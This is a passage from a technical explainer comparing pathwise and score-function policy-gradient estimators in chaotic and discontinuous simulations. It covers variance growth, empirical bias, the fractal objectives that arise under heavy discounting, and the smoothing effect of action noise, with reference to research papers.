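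On a smooth loss, the pathwise estimate is much better than the score-function estimate. For $\varphi(x) = x^2$ with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the true derivative is 2. Both estimates average to 2, but a single pathwise estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, while a single score-function estimate has one of about 10.7. Most of the score-function estimate's spread comes from multiplying a loss of about 1 by $\epsilon/\sigma$, which is typically about 10 in size. Subtracting a constant from the loss, called a *baseline*, removes much of this spread without changing the average, because $\epsilon$ averages to zero. A baseline of 1 reduces the standard deviation to about 2.9, but the score-function method still needs about 200 times as many draws as the pathwise method for the same precision.

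### From one draw to a whole rollout

The step from a single draw to a rollout replaces $x$ with a whole trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$. Its probability is a product,

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $P$ is the environment. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$:

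$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The environment's derivatives drop out because this calculation treats the trajectory as fixed. Changing $\theta$ changes the trajectory's probability but not its states. Multiplying the sum by the total reward gives the score-function gradient. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so each term can be multiplied by only the rewards that follow its action.

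If the policy adds normal noise $w_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its output $\pi(s_t, \theta)$, each term of the sum in the sampling-based estimate is $(\partial\pi/\partial\theta)^{\top} w_t/\sigma^2$. These terms are only added over the steps, whereas the pathwise estimate contains the whole Jacobian product.

The method also works when the trainable parameters are part of the environment. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Path-probability gradients for optimizing force fields against dynamical observables*, adjusted the forces in a molecular simulation until the molecules diffused at the measured rate. Here $P$ depends on $\theta$, but each step contributes only the derivative of the force at that step, multiplied by a fresh random kick. These contributions are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory.

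In one test, a single particle moved over a bumpy surface for 2,000 steps, and the task was to estimate how its diffusion changes with the height of the bumps. Finite differences gave −1.26, and the score-function estimate converged to that value. The pathwise estimate from 2,000 trajectories was −0.06, with a standard deviation of 6.94 between batches. In simulated water, the pathwise gradient overflowed at the first optimisation step. With 64 trajectories per step, the score-function method raised the diffusion coefficient from about a quarter of the measured value to the full value.

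Evolution strategies use the one-draw formula again, with the whole parameter vector in the role of $\mu$ and a complete rollout in the role of $\varphi$. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the gradient of the smoothed objective $F_\sigma$ for a score $F$ as

$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma g)\, g\big],$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal draws. Neither the policy nor the environment has to be differentiable. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) describes two common ways to reduce the variance. One pairs each perturbation with its mirror image, $\theta - \sigma g$. The other subtracts the unperturbed score $F(\theta)$, which acts as a baseline.

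Evolution strategies draw noise once per rollout, while a noisy policy draws it at every step. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the policy's noise terms add up, so the variance of the gradient estimate grows almost linearly with the number of steps. The corresponding term in evolution strategies does not depend on the number of steps.

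### A smooth average under a jagged loss

Metz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function of one variable,

$$\ell(x) = 0.1 \sin\!\Big(\frac{w x}{\pi}\Big) + \Big(\frac{x}{10}\Big)^2 + 0.1,$$

a shallow bowl covered in ripples. They average it over normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging multiplies a ripple of frequency $k = w/\pi$ by $e^{-0.045 k^2}$, which at $k = 20$ is about $10^{-8}$, so only the bowl remains.

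At $x = 5$ the average has a slope of 0.1. Estimating that slope with a typical error of 0.01 takes about 20,000 pathwise samples at $k = 20$ and two million at $k = 200$, because each sample includes the slope of a ripple, which is of order $0.1k$. The score-function estimate, with the average loss as its baseline, takes about 750 samples in both cases, because the height of the ripples doesn't depend on $k$. At low frequencies, Metz and colleagues find that the pathwise estimate has the lower variance. A chaotic rollout resembles this function with a frequency that grows exponentially with the horizon.

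### Thirty steps of cart-pole

*PIPPS* grew out of a puzzling failure of a modified version of PILCO. PILCO learns a probabilistic model of a robot from a few trials and uses the model's predictions to improve the policy, approximating the spread of possible states at each step with a normal distribution. Parmas and colleagues kept the learned model but replaced the approximation with *particles*, individual simulated rollouts with their own random draws, and differentiated through them. The resulting gradients were far too noisy on cart-pole swing-up, a standard task in which a moving cart must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, even though each rollout had only 30 steps.

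To find the cause, they moved the policy's parameters along a random line and estimated the gradient from 1,000 particles at each point. The pathwise estimate behaved well at one end of the line, but its variance was about $4 \times 10^5$ times larger at the other, where they calculated that an accurate estimate would take about $4 \times 10^8$ particles. Because they had fixed the random draws, the pathwise gradient was the exact derivative of the 1,000-particle average, so it followed ripples in that average too small to see on a plot.

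They also plotted the remaining cost against the position of the cart and pole after the first step. The surface was smooth under the well-behaved policy and erratic under the other. The pathwise method averages the slopes of this surface, while the score-function method averages its heights. To check that the true average was smooth, they compared the score-function gradient with finite differences over parameter changes large enough to skip the small-scale variation, and the two agreed. They write that "even millions of particles would not suffice" for the pathwise gradient, but their score-function estimates were accurate with a few hundred. They call the problem the "curse of chaos", though their evidence is the erratic surface rather than a measured Lyapunov exponent.

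Their remedy, *total propagation*, combines the two estimates during a single backward pass. At each step, starting from the last, the algorithm computes the gradient of the future cost in two ways for every particle. The pathwise version passes the gradient from the following step back through one more Jacobian. The score-function version uses the future cost itself, less a baseline. The algorithm measures how much each version varies between particles and gives the score-function version the weight

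$$k = \frac{\sigma_{\text{path}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{path}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{score}}^2}.$$

Total propagation passes the weighted average back to the previous step. Where the chain of Jacobians has become noisy, the weight $k$ on the score-function estimate is close to 1, so that estimate in effect starts a new chain. In the bad region, the variance of the full pathwise gradient was more than a million times that of the other estimates. Total propagation could still use short stretches of pathwise gradient there, and had 10 to 50 per cent less variance than the score-function estimate alone with 250 or fewer particles.

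Parmas and colleagues then trained policies with 300 particles, repeating each experiment 100 times. These are the shares of runs that learned the task:

| Task | Noise variance | Pathwise | Score-function | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.01 × base | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Cart-pole | base | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart-pole | 16 × base | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| Unicycle balancing | low | 80% | 47% | 94% |

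The cart-pole rows use a cost based on the pole's angle, so only one swing direction is correct. With a cost that allowed either direction, total propagation succeeded in only 48 per cent of runs at the base noise level, and PILCO in 73 per cent. The pathwise method did better than expected from its variance in the worst region, so a useless gradient at some parameter settings did not make every training run fail. At low noise, the score-function method had the lowest success rate of the three.

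### Where the two variances cross

Suh and colleagues found the same reversal on a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system. They differentiated the final cost with respect to the starting position. As the horizon grew, the variance of the pathwise estimate rose above that of the score-function estimate.

They also proved an upper limit on the score-function variance that does not contain the environment's derivatives:

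$$\text{variance} \;\le\; \frac{B_V^2 B_\pi^2}{N} \cdot \frac{H n}{\sigma^2}.$$

$N$ is the number of rollouts, $H$ the horizon, $n$ the number of noise components per step and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. $B_V$ is the largest possible total cost of a rollout, and $B_\pi$ is an upper bound on how strongly the parameters affect the policy's output in a single step. The factor $Hn$ appears because the noise is independent across steps, so the squared sizes of the noise terms add.

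A rough calculation shows when exponentially growing pathwise variance would exceed such a limit. With $N$, $B_V$ and $B_\pi$ set to 1 and eight noise components with $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit is $800H$. If the pathwise derivative grows as $e^{0.1H}$, a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per step, its variance grows roughly as $e^{0.2H}$. At 50 steps the pathwise variance is about 22,000 and the limit is 40,000. The variance overtakes the limit between 53 and 54 steps, when both are about 42,600, and either method would need about that many rollouts to bring the typical error down to 1. At 200 steps the score-function method would need at most 160,000 rollouts and the pathwise method about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

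This compares an idealised growth law with an upper bound. The actual score-function variance may be far below the bound, which would move the crossing to a shorter horizon. But $B_V$ usually rises with the horizon when costs accumulate at every step, which would move the crossing to a longer one. The crossing depends most on the exponent. Lowering the exponent to 0.01 per step moves the crossing to about 660 steps, whereas cutting the noise tenfold raises the bound a hundredfold but delays the crossing by only about 25 steps.

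Premise 2 is therefore right about the pathwise estimate when the rollout is long and chaotic enough. It does not hold for the gradient itself, because the score-function method estimates the same gradient with an amount of computation that need not grow exponentially.

A very large pathwise variance may come from only a few samples. In *∇Mimic* (2026), a study of simulated humanoids that learn to follow recorded motions, the median gradient stayed flat over 32 steps while the largest gradients grew by eight to nine orders of magnitude relative to it. Clipping each sample's gradient before averaging limits the influence of these extremes. Clipping only the average would leave its direction determined by the extreme samples. *∇Mimic* uses per-sample clipping for tasks with a smooth reward at every step, and predicts that pathwise methods will be less useful when the reward is seconds away.

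### When every derivative misses a jump

High variance is a sign that an estimate is unreliable, but near a jump in the loss, the pathwise estimate can be wrong without having high variance. Suh and colleagues show this with the Heaviside function $H(x)$, which is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 otherwise. With zero-mean normal noise $w$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $H(\theta + w)$ is the probability that $\theta + w$ is not negative. This probability rises smoothly with $\theta$, and its slope at $\theta = 0$ is $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, or about 4 for $\sigma = 0.1$. But $H$ is flat on both sides of the jump, so every sampled derivative is zero, and the pathwise estimate is zero with no variance, however many samples one takes. The score-function estimate stays unbiased because it uses the values of $H$ on both sides of the jump instead of its derivatives.

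Many simulators replace jumps with steep ramps. The pathwise estimate is then unbiased in principle, but a small batch may contain no draws that land on the ramp. Suppose a ramp of width 0.0001 replaces the jump at zero, again with $\sigma = 0.1$. About four draws in 10,000 land on the ramp, where the derivative is 10,000, so the expected gradient is correctly 4. But a batch of 100 draws misses the ramp about 96 per cent of the time, and the estimate is again zero with no measured variance. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. It arises in simulated friction, for example, where a narrower ramp makes the physics more realistic but increases the true variance of the gradient.

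Empirical bias is a problem for total propagation and any other method that trusts the estimate with the smaller measured variance. Suh and colleagues therefore added a safeguard to their own mixture, the *α-order* estimate:

$$\hat g_\alpha = \alpha\, \hat g_{\text{path}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \hat g_{\text{score}}, \qquad \varepsilon + \alpha\, \lVert \hat g_{\text{path}} - \hat g_{\text{score}} \rVert \le \gamma.$$

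The method chooses the $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that minimises the measured variance, subject to the inequality. $\varepsilon$ is a margin of error for the score-function estimate, and the user sets the tolerance $\gamma$. If the two estimates disagree too much, the method has to reduce $\alpha$. If $\varepsilon$ alone exceeds $\gamma$, it uses only the score-function estimate.

In a simulated tennis task, a paddle had to bounce balls to a target over 200 steps. The policy trained with pathwise gradients missed many balls. The score-function method and a mixture of the two methods both found policies that worked, the mixture slightly faster. In another task, one block had to push a second to a goal. The pathwise method did better when the simulator modelled contact with a soft spring, and the score-function method did better when the spring was a hundred times stiffer.

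### Is bias or variance the main obstacle?

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed that empirical bias occurs in the discontinuous cases. They also found two problems with the safeguard. The tolerance $\gamma$ needed separate tuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to $10^8$. With small batches, the margin $\varepsilon$ became so wide that the method often abandoned good pathwise gradients.

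They propose a test that needs less data. If the losses in a batch vary widely, the derivatives should vary too, unless the batch has missed something. For a loss $f$ with average sampled gradient $\bar g$ and measured gradient variance $\hat v$, the test requires

$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \;\ge\; 2(1 - c)\, \frac{\operatorname{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2} - 2 \lVert \bar g \rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_v$ allows for error in measuring the variance and $c$ sets how far the loss may depart from a quadratic. For the Heaviside function at $\theta = 0$, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $c = 0.3$, the right side is 35 and the measured gradient variance is zero, so the test fails and the method switches to the score-function estimate. The value $c = 0.3$ worked on all of Suh and colleagues' tasks.

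On more standard robot tasks, however, bias mattered little. Onoda and colleagues trained policies for a cart-pole, a one-legged Hopper and the Ant, making ground contact 50 times stiffer for the Hopper and 10 times stiffer for the Ant. On the Ant, the pathwise and score-function methods each did poorly on their own. Weighting them by inverse variance, with no check for jumps, worked much better, and the α-order safeguard did not improve on this even after tuning. Setting the weights separately for each time step and action component worked best. Even in the stiff version of the pushing task, where they had expected bias, the mixture weights ended up close to the plain inverse-variance weights, which suggested that variance was the problem.

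These results suggest that variance was a bigger problem than jumps in the tasks tested. Chaos may not have caused that variance, since stiff contact can also produce it. The per-step method also uses a critic to estimate future reward, so its success doesn't show that derivatives remain useful when carried through a complete long rollout.

### What sampling costs

The score-function method estimates the gradient from scalar rewards, and its estimates become noisier as the number of dimensions grows. Onoda and colleagues give a simple example in which the reward is the sum of $d$ independent normal variables, so every component of the true gradient is 1. Each pathwise sample gives this gradient exactly, whereas a score-function sample is correct only on average. Each of its components has a variance of $d + 1$, because random changes in all the other variables also affect the reward. The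 number of samples needed for a given relative precision therefore grows in proportion to $d$. With 1,000 samples, the relative error was about 4.5 per cent for one variable and 36 per cent for 128.

For evolution strategies, $d$ is in principle the number of trainable parameters, but Qiu and colleagues' success with language models shows that the parameter count alone does not determine how much computation is required.

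Derivatives are well worth using when the closed loop is stable. Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, compared pathwise (derivative-based) and score-function (sampling-based) estimates on a stable linear system. The pathwise variance grew linearly with the horizon, while the score-function variance grew quadratically and was about 140 times larger at 20 steps. As they made the loop less stable, both variances rose, and the pathwise advantage lasted only until disturbances began to grow over time.

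They also trained a small network to steer a point through a narrow slit in 40 steps. The pathwise method succeeded with one rollout per update. The score-function method succeeded only 10 to 12 per cent of the time, even with 4,096 rollouts, because random actions rarely found the opening, while the derivative of the reward pointed towards it from the start. The comparison is not quite even, because the pathwise rollouts contained no random actions, so the two methods optimised slightly different objectives.

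The main task was to fly a simulated quadrotor through a moving gap, with rollouts of up to 150 steps. PPO, the score-function method that had done better on Metz and colleagues' Ant task, needed 19 times as many simulated steps as pathwise training and about 45 times as long in the four of five runs that converged. PPO used different reward weights and a curriculum of increasing difficulty, so Bianco and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the gradient estimate.

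The score-function method also depends on noise. Without noise, all rollouts from the same start are identical, so there are no differences in reward to compare. With very little noise, the differences are tiny and the factor $1/\sigma$ magnifies whatever else varies between rollouts, which is why the method did poorly on cart-pole at the lowest noise level. When Parmas and colleagues multiplied the noise variance in the learned model by 100 in that setting, the success rate of total propagation rose from 82 to 96 per cent.

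In Wang, Song and colleagues' molecular simulations, the noise comes with friction, and the variance of the path's score term falls proportionally as friction rises. But stronger friction also alters the diffusion they were trying to match. More noise generally reduces the compute needed to estimate the gradient, but it also changes the average that training optimises, which may then no longer represent the original objective.

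## When the training objective itself is rough

With enough rollouts, the score-function method can estimate a gradient to any accuracy, if the gradient exists. If the objective is so jagged that it has no slope at the current parameters, more rollouts do not help, because the estimates have nothing to converge to. Even an exact gradient may be of little use, as on the logistic map after 50 steps. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) argues that the shape of the objective would make training a policy difficult even with a perfectly estimated gradient. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) argues that some chaotic control problems have no gradient.

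### Measuring roughness

Their argument uses *Hölder continuity*, which describes how quickly a function's changes must shrink as the steps in its input shrink. A function $g$ is Hölder continuous at $x$ with exponent $\alpha$ if, for some constant $C$ and all $y$ close to $x$,

$$|g(y) - g(x)| \le C\, |y - x|^{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, halving the step halves the largest possible change, and the function is called *Lipschitz continuous*. It can have corners, as $|x|$ does at zero, but a function that is Lipschitz throughout a region has a slope at almost every point there.

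With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, halving the bound requires a step one quarter as long. The function $\sqrt{|x|}$ behaves this way at zero. It rises by 0.1 over a step of 0.01, an average slope of 10, and by 0.01 over a step of 0.0001, an average slope of 100. The average slope grows without limit as the step shrinks, so the function has no derivative at zero. A function also has no derivative at any other point where the largest valid exponent is below 1.

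### Chaos against the discount factor

Wang, Herbert and Gao study rollouts that never end. To keep the total cost finite, they use a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later costs count for less:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one step and $J$ is the objective to minimise. The weights decay at a rate of $-\ln\gamma$ per step, while nearby trajectories separate at the rate of the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. If the weights decay faster, the effect of a small change on the total cost stays proportional to the change, and the objective is Lipschitz. If $\lambda$ is larger than $-\ln\gamma$, the theorem guarantees only a Hölder exponent of

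$$\alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

The theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic, the set of states is bounded, and the dynamics, cost and policy are all Lipschitz. It also assumes that two trajectories that start a distance $\delta$ apart are at most a constant times $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ apart after $t$ steps.

The proof first compares the total costs of two such trajectories, splitting the sum over steps into three parts. In the early part the trajectories are still close, so the difference in cost at step $t$ is at most proportional to $\gamma^t e^{\lambda t}\delta$. In the late part they may be anywhere, but costs are bounded, so the remaining differences add up to at most a constant times $\gamma^t$. To prove an exponent $p$, both parts have to be of order $\delta^p$. The early bound is good enough up to step

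$$T_{\text{early}} \approx \frac{1-p}{\lambda + \ln\gamma}\, \ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

and the late bound from step

$$T_{\text{late}} \approx \frac{p}{-\ln\gamma}\, \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The middle part is any steps in between, which neither bound controls. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, trying to prove $p = 0.2$ leaves a gap from about step 123 to step 275, and the gap widens as $\delta$ shrinks. The largest $p$ that closes the gap is $-\ln\gamma/\lambda$. At that $p$, the gap's start and end both equal $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$, which is roughly when the two trajectories get as far apart as they can.

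A second step extends the result from starting states to policy parameters. The difference in total cost between a new policy and the old one is a discounted sum of small differences, one for each state the new policy reaches. Each is the cost of taking one action from the new policy in that state and then following the old policy, minus the cost of following the old policy throughout. The bound for nearby states applies to each difference, and the discount keeps their sum finite.

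The result depends strongly on the discount. If $\lambda = 0.1$, a disturbance grows by about 10.5 per cent per step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discount weights decay at a rate of 0.105, slightly faster than the trajectories separate, and the objective is Lipschitz. At $\gamma = 0.99$, they decay at a rate of only 0.010, and the guaranteed exponent is about 0.10. Making a parameter step 1,000 times smaller then only about halves the bound on the change in $J$, and reducing the bound tenfold would require a step about nine billion times smaller.

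### What the theorem does and does not prove

Wang, Herbert and Gao's "non-smoothness" theorem gives an upper bound on how much the objective can change, but does not prove that it changes that much. They note that a constant cost meets all the assumptions and gives a flat objective, however chaotic the dynamics are.

They also give an example that attains the bound. The state is a number between −1 and 1, each step multiplies it by $\theta > 1$ and cuts it off at the ends of the interval, and the cost at each step is its absolute value. A rollout that starts at exactly zero stays there, so its total cost is zero. With $\theta = e^{0.1}$, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a start at $10^{-6}$, the state reaches 1 after about 139 steps and the total cost is about 28, out of a possible 100. Starting at $10^{-9}$ still gives a total of about 14. But this system isn't chaotic. Zero is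 an unstable equilibrium, and the total cost has a slope at almost every other starting state, so its graph has one sharp cusp and no fractal structure.

The logistic map supplies a chaotic case. Its states are $s_t = \sin^2(2^t\varphi_0)$, and if the cost of each step is the state itself, the total is

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} - \frac12 \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \cos\!\big(2^{t+1}\varphi_0\big).$$

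The sum is a Weierstrass function, the classic example of a continuous curve without a slope. Hardy proved in 1916 that a sum of this form has no derivative anywhere if the weight ratio times the frequency ratio is at least 1, which here means $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$. Below one half, the derivative exists everywhere. The theorem gives the same threshold, since $\lambda = \ln 2$. So a chaotic system with ordinary costs can have a total cost that is not differentiable with respect to the starting state at any point.

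Training the map's growth parameter instead gives an objective whose roughness depends on the parameter's value. Wang, Herbert and Gao plot $J$ for parameters from 3.3 to 3.9 at discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and the curve becomes more jagged as $\gamma$ rises. Below about 3.57 the map settles into regular cycles, and stable cycles reappear in narrow windows above that value, although the paper describes the whole range as chaotic.

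The infinite horizon also matters, because a finite sum of differentiable steps is differentiable, as Wang, Herbert and Gao acknowledge. A rollout with a fixed number of smooth steps therefore never has a truly fractal objective, but its objective can be smooth only at very small scales. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a disturbance grows about 150-fold over 50 steps, and the objective is almost linear for changes much smaller than one part in 150. Over 400 steps, the disturbance grows about $2 \times 10^{17}$-fold, and the objective is smooth only for changes below about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic can't resolve changes that small near 1, so the smoothness would be of no use to a training program.

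### Testing for roughness by sampling

An objective with thousands of parameters cannot be plotted in full, so Wang, Herbert and Gao devised a sampling test. They add normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the parameters many times, measure the variance of $J$ across the samples, and repeat for several small values of $\sigma$. For a Lipschitz objective, the variance shrinks at least as fast as $\sigma^2$, so a plot of the log variance against $\ln\sigma$ has a slope of about 2 or more. An objective with Hölder exponent $\alpha$ can have a slope as low as $2\alpha$.

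They applied the test to three simulated systems with small neural-network policies and random weights, using $\gamma = 0.9$:

| System | Slope | Implied Hölder exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1.980 | about 1 |
| Acrobot | 0.863 | about 0.43 |
| Hopper | 0.504 | about 0.25 |

The pendulum served as the non-chaotic comparison. The acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links, is well known for chaotic motion. Wang, Herbert and Gao also plotted $J$ along an estimated gradient direction. The curve for the one-legged Hopper was almost straight at $\gamma = 0.8$, was somewhat rough at 0.9 and looked completely jagged at 0.99, the value most practitioners use.

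The order of the three systems and the effect of the discount both fit the theory, but the exponents are harder to interpret. The objective in the experiments was the sum of the first 1,000 terms, which is differentiable if the dynamics are, so a slope below 2 describes the objective only at the perturbation sizes sampled. A smooth curve with ripples much narrower than $\sigma$ would also give a low slope. The Hopper's random weights had a standard deviation of 10, compared with 0.05 for the other two. Weights that large tend to saturate the network's tanh units, which makes the policy switch abruptly between actions and may account for some of the roughness. All three policies were also untrained, like those whose Jacobians Metz and colleagues measured.

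### Action noise as heat

PPO and similar methods often solve chaotic control problems even when the objectives are this rough. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) attributes this to the random noise that these methods add to a policy's actions. In mathematics, *mollification* means smoothing a function by averaging it over small shifts.

Let $Q(a)$ be the total reward after taking action $a$ in some fixed state and following the policy from then on. A policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ receives on average

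$$u(\mu, \sigma^2) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

This average obeys the heat equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial (\sigma^2)} = \frac12\, \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial \mu^2},$$

with the mean action as position and the noise variance as time. $Q$ is the initial temperature along a rod, and raising the noise has the same effect as letting the heat spread for longer. Heat evens out fine differences first, just as averaging removed the ripples from Metz and colleagues' bowl. A ripple of frequency $k$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. The average has a slope for any positive $\sigma$, even if $Q$ has none. A method that trains a noisy policy therefore has a gradient to estimate, although it belongs to a different objective from that of the noise-free policy.

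The Weierstrass sum lets us calculate what such smoothing removes. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the starting angle $\varphi_0$, the cosine from step 5 keeps 81 per cent of its size, the one from step 7 keeps 4 per cent, and the one from step 8 keeps about two millionths. The smoothed total has a gentle slope because the noise has erased the starting state's influence on the distant future, so the slope contains almost no information about costs after step 7. Ten times less noise would preserve only three or four more steps. A policy is in a better position than a starting state, because it acts again at every step and can correct the effects of earlier noise.

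Training usually aims for a deterministic policy, so the noise must eventually be removed. By the maximum principle for the heat equation, no policy with positive noise can be a strict local maximum of $u$, because a nearby policy with slightly less noise always does at least as well. If the noise level is itself trainable, training therefore tends to reduce it, which brings back the original roughness. Removing the noise corresponds to running the heat equation backwards, which is *ill-posed*. An arbitrarily small error in the smoothed function can correspond to an enormous difference in the original, or give a function that no original could have produced. Wang, Herbert and Gao conclude that small disturbances during training can lead to very different final policies as the noise approaches zero. These results concern the actions in one state. When training combines many states, their gradients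 may cancel, so the theory does not guarantee that a noisy policy will reach a good solution.

They had already found in their 2023 paper that noise does not always restore smoothness. In a variant of the multiply-and-cut-off system, the action is random, and a trainable parameter sets both the width of the noise and a small push away from zero. At the parameter value where the noise vanishes, the objective has the same Hölder exponent as before, $-\ln\gamma/\lambda$.

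### Too little noise, too much noise and narrow optima

Wang, Herbert and Gao trained the Hopper to stand upright with four fixed noise levels, using five random seeds for each. Training was stable and successful with $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, but failed with $\sigma = 0.005$ and $\sigma = 5$. They attribute the failure at $\sigma = 0.005$ to an objective almost as jagged as the noise-free one. At $\sigma = 5$, training failed because the noise had smoothed out the good policies. The usable range spanned at least a factor of ten, so the noise level did not need fine tuning for the Hopper.

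They also plotted the noise-free objective before and after successful training. It looked fractal around the random initial policy and was smooth around the trained one, which kept the Hopper standing steadily. A double pendulum gave a similar result. Its initial controller could not hold it upright but was close to one that could. After 50 rounds of training, the pendulum balanced and the surface of $Q$ was smooth. In both tasks, the roughness hindered training at the start but was gone by the end, probably because a policy that keeps a body still also stops nearby trajectories from separating.

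Noise can also smooth away the best solution. Suppose a reward has a bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width 0.01 at the best action, and a bell-shaped hill of height 0.5 and width 1 elsewhere. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ reduces the peak to about 0.10 and leaves the hill at about 0.50. If the action has two components, the peak falls to about 0.01. A method that follows the smoothed objective will then climb the hill, even with perfect gradient estimates, although the peak is still the best deterministic policy.

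A simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has a rough training objective even though its dynamics aren't chaotic. It hovers only if its two motors produce equal thrust, and a slight mismatch makes it flip and fall. The objective has a spike at the best controller. Wang, Herbert and Gao calculated that controller with standard control theory, then started policy-gradient training from it with action noise of 0.1. The return collapsed after the first round of updates and did not recover within 50 rounds.

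They attribute the collapse to smoothing, which is plausible because independent noise on the two motors unbalances the craft at almost every step. But they also scaled every gradient to the same length, so each update moved the controller by a fixed distance even when the estimated slope was close to zero. A fixed step may be enough to move the controller off a narrow spike. They tested only one noise level here, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes. Policy gradients do not fail on quadrotors in general, since PPO usually learned Bianco and colleagues' gap-flying task.

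### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Another response to rough objectives is to change what the critic has to predict. An ordinary critic predicts the average return from a state. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, the critic predicts the whole probability distribution of returns. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* proves a smoothness result for that distribution. It measures the distance between two distributions by the *Wasserstein distance* $W_1$, the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other. If $Z(s)$ is the distribution of returns from state $s$, for some fixed first action, then

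$$W_1\big(Z(s_1), Z(s_2)\big) \le \frac{K_R}{1 - \gamma K_P}\, \lVert s_1 - s_2 \rVert.$$

$K_R$ limits how fast the reward changes with the state. $K_P$ limits how far apart the distributions of the next state can be, relative to the distance between the current states. The bound requires $\gamma K_P < 1$.

The paper notes that this condition gives no advantage in a fully observed deterministic system, where $K_P$ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch a distance. It suggests that the noise in most practical problems makes $K_P$ much smaller, but this doesn't follow for the simplest kind, where noise from the same distribution is added to every next state. If two noise-free next states are 0.1 apart, the resulting distributions are also 0.1 apart. Noise lowers $K_P$ only if it is broad enough to average over the folds within a single step of the dynamics. The assumption is therefore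 more demanding than the paper implies by calling it mild. The paper also points out that where the assumption holds, the average return varies smoothly too. The advantage the paper claims for the distributional method is a better-behaved loss for training the critic.

The experiments tested that claim by comparing DQN, which learns the average return of each action, with QRDQN, which learns 201 quantiles of it. On the logistic map the two critics learned similar value functions, but QRDQN's prediction errors varied less from state to state. DQN's gradients varied much more in size and sometimes shrank to about $10^{-7}$. The effect on performance was smaller. With six seeds per method, QRDQN had only a marginal or inconsistent advantage in stabilising a chaotic map at a fixed point. Its advantage was clearer when a weak swimmer had to reach a goal through a chaotic flow that the swimmer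 could not suppress.

PPO, which used an ordinary critic, needed about a fifth of the training time of the other two methods and achieved the highest return on every task except the logistic map. The paper attributes PPO's success to the smoothing effect of its action noise. But the methods also differed in other ways, such as network size and data collection, so the comparison doesn't establish that explanation. It does show that learning in these chaotic systems didn't require a distributional critic.

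### The landscape around trained policies

The roughness experiments so far mostly used random initial policies. Researchers have also mapped the *return landscape*, the return as a function of the policy's parameters, around policies that training has already improved. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compared these with landscapes for optimising a fixed list of torques, chosen in advance, for simulated robots. The torque landscapes acquired more peaks or noise as the episodes lengthened from 1 to 20 seconds, while those for policies trained with PPO and another method were much smoother. A likely reason is that a policy can use feedback to correct disturbances, unlike a fixed list of torques.

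However, policy landscapes can also be rough on a finer scale. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from different stages of training with the common algorithms PPO, TD3 and SAC. They updated each policy once in 1,000 alternative ways, each using a different batch of data, and ran every resulting policy for 1,000 steps. The simulator and policies were deterministic, so all the variation in return came from the small differences in parameters. Policies with the same average return after an update could have very different spreads of returns. For some policies, up to about a tenth of the updates cut the return by at least half.

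Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failing rollouts from the same neighbourhood. In a typical pair, both robots collected reward at almost the same rate until one suddenly misstepped. A two-legged walker fell, which ended its episode. A HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, got stuck in a position with little reward and only sometimes recovered. This looks like crossing the boundary between two basins of attraction, one for a stable gait and one for a fall. We cannot tell from the reward curves alone whether a chaotic gait had been amplifying the difference before the misstep.

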